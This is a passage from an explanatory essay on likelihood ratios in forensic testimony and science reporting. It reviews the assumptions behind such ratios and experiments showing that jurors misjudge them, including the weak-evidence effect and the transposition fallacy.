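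This matters because competent experts can arrive at different ratios, depending on their modelling choices. Suppose a glass fragment on a suspect's jacket bends light exactly as a broken window does. If one in 200 pieces of window glass would match, the ratio is 200. But the fragment may have come from a bottle, so an expert might instead compare it with the fragments found on ordinary people's clothes. If one in 20 of those would match, the ratio is 20. These figures are invented, but experts do have to choose which population to compare with.

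In the published version, Iyer and Lund (2017) propose a "lattice of assumptions", which orders sets of assumptions from weak to strong. An analyst calculates the range of likelihood ratios that each set permits. The ranges narrow as the assumptions become stronger, forming an "uncertainty pyramid" that shows how much the ratio depends on the assumptions. The 1887 ether experiment would have a very wide pyramid, since changing the assumed error curve moved its ratio from 401 to 10⁸⁷.

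Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method* reports Lund and Iyer's warning that using the likelihood ratio as a one-size-fits-all method could lead to conclusions based on unsupported assumptions. They do not want to ban the ratio, however. In NIST's 2017 statement on their paper, Lund says researchers should keep looking for the most effective way to communicate the weight of evidence to non-experts.

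The critics answer in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) that everyone already agrees a court should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration. Defenders of likelihood ratios also point out that nobody can avoid the comparison, whether or not the expert calls the result a likelihood ratio. Learning that the suspect and the offender are both blond is useless without some idea of how common blond hair is.

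Both replies are correct, but they don't remove the problem. A juror can consider an expert's ratio critically only if she knows what it assumes and how much it would change under other assumptions. ENFSI recommends that experts explore this, and some give the court a range. In examples from the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty*, fibres might provide 50 times more support for an activity having taken place in the living room than in the bedroom or, as a range, between 10 and 100 times more.

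Ranges matter most when the expert has no data. ENFSI allows ratios based on experience if the expert can explain the grounds for them. Martire, Edmond and colleagues, in *On the likelihood of “encapsulating all uncertainty”*, object that such personal probabilities depend on fallible memory and judgement, and doubt that a ratio based on them can capture all the uncertainty. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. If a feature occurs in 5% of people's handwriting, an estimate of 25% would cut the ratio from 20 to 4.

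### How far people move

Researchers test whether people understand a likelihood ratio by asking for their odds of guilt before and after they hear it. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the effective likelihood ratio. Someone who moves from 2 to 1 against guilt to 3 to 1 in favour has an effective ratio of 6, even if the expert stated a different one.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios. In nearly all the studies that compared people's answers with Bayes' rule, the average effective ratio, which is the ratio implied by how much people changed their odds, was much too close to 1. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often less than 10.

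People usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but in one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect. Ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect, which was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into small and large, with a boundary between 100 and 450.

Some of the caution may be reasonable, because a juror who suspects a laboratory error should discount the ratio. Several experiments also gave a ratio for the source of a trace but then asked about guilt, which is a different question. But distrust of the laboratory can't easily explain why a ratio of 55 had no more effect than a ratio of 5.

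Results also depend on how researchers collect answers. Thompson and Newman recruited 541 American adults online to read about a sexual assault case. About half wrote down their odds of guilt. The others ticked a box on a 17-step scale from "impossible" through one chance in 10 million, one in a million and so on up to "certain". Those who wrote down odds had a median effective ratio of 1.5. Those who used the scale changed their estimates, on average, as if the ratio were about 100 when the expert called it a million, and about 10 when the expert called it 100.

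The scale may have made extreme answers easier to give, or people may have moved their answers up a step or two without thinking about the numbers. Thompson and Newman prefer the first explanation but can't rule out the second. Either way, the experiments are better for comparing formats than for measuring exactly how much people undervalue evidence.

### Weak support taken as evidence against

*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, with 494 and 411 participants, in which people read a summary of a theft trial. The expert in the trial gave either a number or words from a verbal scale. In the first experiment the numbers were 4.5, 450 and 495,000. People changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires, and 495,000 had no more effect than 450.

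When the expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution, the typical participant became less confident of guilt, even though a likelihood ratio of 4.5 should have multiplied their odds of guilt by 4.5. Martire and colleagues call this drop in confidence the weak-evidence effect. It was strongest when the expert expressed the strength of the evidence in words, and it did not appear when the weak evidence favoured the defence.

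People may react this way partly because they expect the prosecution to have strong evidence and are disappointed by anything less. That could be sensible if a weak result suggested that the police had looked for something better and failed. But expectations can't fully explain the effect, because it also depends heavily on wording. In a follow-up experiment that Morrison and colleagues describe, 64% of participants showed the effect after reading only a phrase such as "weak or limited support". The figure fell to 32% when they also saw the full verbal scale, and to 13% when they saw a number instead.

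### Numbers against words

A disadvantage of numbers is that people may confuse them with the odds of guilt. Thompson and Newman compared three formats. Some participants read that the results were a hundred or a million times more likely if the trace came from the suspect. Others read that a randomly chosen person or shoe had a one in a hundred or one in a million chance of matching, which is called the random match probability. The rest read that the evidence offered "moderate" or "very strong" support.

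For a clear match, a random-match probability and a likelihood ratio contain the same information, but people sometimes responded to them differently. Participants gave more weight to the stronger DNA match in every format, but for shoeprints, their answers in odds depended on the strength of the match only in the random-match group. With extreme answers trimmed, the average effective ratio in that group rose from 1.7 for one in a hundred to 11.1 for one in a million. In the likelihood-ratio group, it was 4.4 for a ratio of a hundred and 1.3 for a million, a difference that could be due to chance. Thompson and Newman suspect that a frequency made the shoeprint seem more scientific, while "a million times more likely" sounded like a conclusion without evidence.

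Participants then judged whether various statements were correct interpretations of the expert's testimony. Of those given likelihood ratios, 86% accepted at least one transposed statement, compared with 78% of those given random match probabilities and 26% of those given words. Participants still rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Of those who accepted a transposed statement but made no error in the other direction, 32% convicted the defendant, compared with 15% of those who made neither error.

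These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the false statements closely resembled what the expert had said. The fallacy is much rarer when researchers infer it from people's own odds. Verbal statements don't reliably prevent it either. In a later experiment in the review, 84% of people who had read them failed to spot a transposed statement, compared with 93% of those who had read likelihood ratios and 74% of those who had read random match probabilities.

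Professionals make the mistake too, though less often. In a 1998 study, criminal-justice professionals accepted transposed statements 15% of the time, compared with 32% for forensic-science students and 69% for forensic-medicine students.

### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is for the expert to explain what the ratio means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested this with videos of an expert who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Leaving out people who started at even odds, for whom the fallacy gives the right answer, the results were:

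| | With explanation | Without explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the ratio itself as their final odds | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped. The explanation may have been part of the problem, because its first worked example started from even odds, which made the ratio and the final odds look like the same thing. It also used a ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case.

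Tables that convert prior probabilities into posterior ones have not clearly helped. In one study, people who heard a likelihood ratio of 25 had median effective ratios between 4.5 and 9.0, while those who also saw such a table had medians between 4.1 and 5.4. Another study got better results with a verbal scale, but Morrison and colleagues could not work out how it had calculated effective ratios from its inconsistent answer scales.

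Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research doesn't show which format is best. They want future experiments to use numerical ratios, ask for answers in odds, choose cases where the prior odds are far from even, and eventually test groups who deliberate as juries do. They also want researchers to ask people both what they believe and what Bayes' rule implies, to distinguish misunderstanding from distrust.

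### From suspects to theories

All 17 papers tested likelihood ratios with DNA, fingerprints, footwear or voice recordings, and none tested them with scientific theories. We can only guess whether their findings apply to reports on relativity or evolution. Physicists may handle ratios better than jurors do, but newspaper readers probably won't.

The weak-evidence effect is the most worrying result for reports about theories. The 2026 comparison of atomic clocks favoured special relativity by 2.2 to 1 over a rival theory in which relativity is slightly wrong. If readers of science news respond as the mock jurors did, calling this result "weak support for relativity" could make them doubt relativity. Giving the number as well would be safer. Readers who treat ratios of 450 and 495,000 alike are also unlikely to learn anything from the difference between 10⁸⁷ and 10³⁴⁷.

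ENFSI's rule that the value of findings cannot be assessed without an alternative applies equally well to theories. So does its warning against choosing the alternative that gives the largest ratio, and Theobald's critics made much the same complaint about his version of separate origins.

These rules are easier to follow in court. The hypothesis that someone else left the blood is more specific than a catch-all, because that person belongs to a human population whose DNA geneticists have sampled. They can therefore estimate how often a stranger would match and, separately, how often a brother would. Nobody has a comparable sample of universes in which special relativity is false, or of independently evolved genetic codes.

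Laboratories can also check their ratios using samples whose sources they know. If they compare thousands of pairs of samples from different people, a sound method should give a ratio of 1,000 or more in favor of a common source in at most one comparison in 1,000. Physicists can run similar checks on simulated data, as Ong and colleagues did for dark energy, but a simulation tests the calculation, not whether the list of rival theories is complete.

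The same difficulty arises in ordinary argument. The forum post *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* suggests that people state likelihood ratios when they discuss evidence. Its example, with invented numbers, concerns whether minimum wages help low-skilled workers. The ratios are 1 to 3 for economic theory, 1.2 to 1 for one empirical paper and 5 to 1 for a survey of economists, which multiply to 2 to 1 in favour. One commenter objected that nobody can test how probable the survey result would have been if minimum wages were harmful. The post proposes a game that would score people's probabilities before and after they see evidence. That could train people on questions with known answers, but it would not give them a way to check a likelihood ratio for general relativity.

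The division of labour is also less natural in science. A DNA analyst has no special knowledge of the suspect's alibi, so the court loses nothing by setting the prior itself. But a physicist who reports a ratio often knows more than the reader about why a prior should be high or low, such as the coincidence between forces that counts against Lorentz's ether. Physicists can state those reasons separately from the ratio, so that readers can use them without adopting the physicist's odds.
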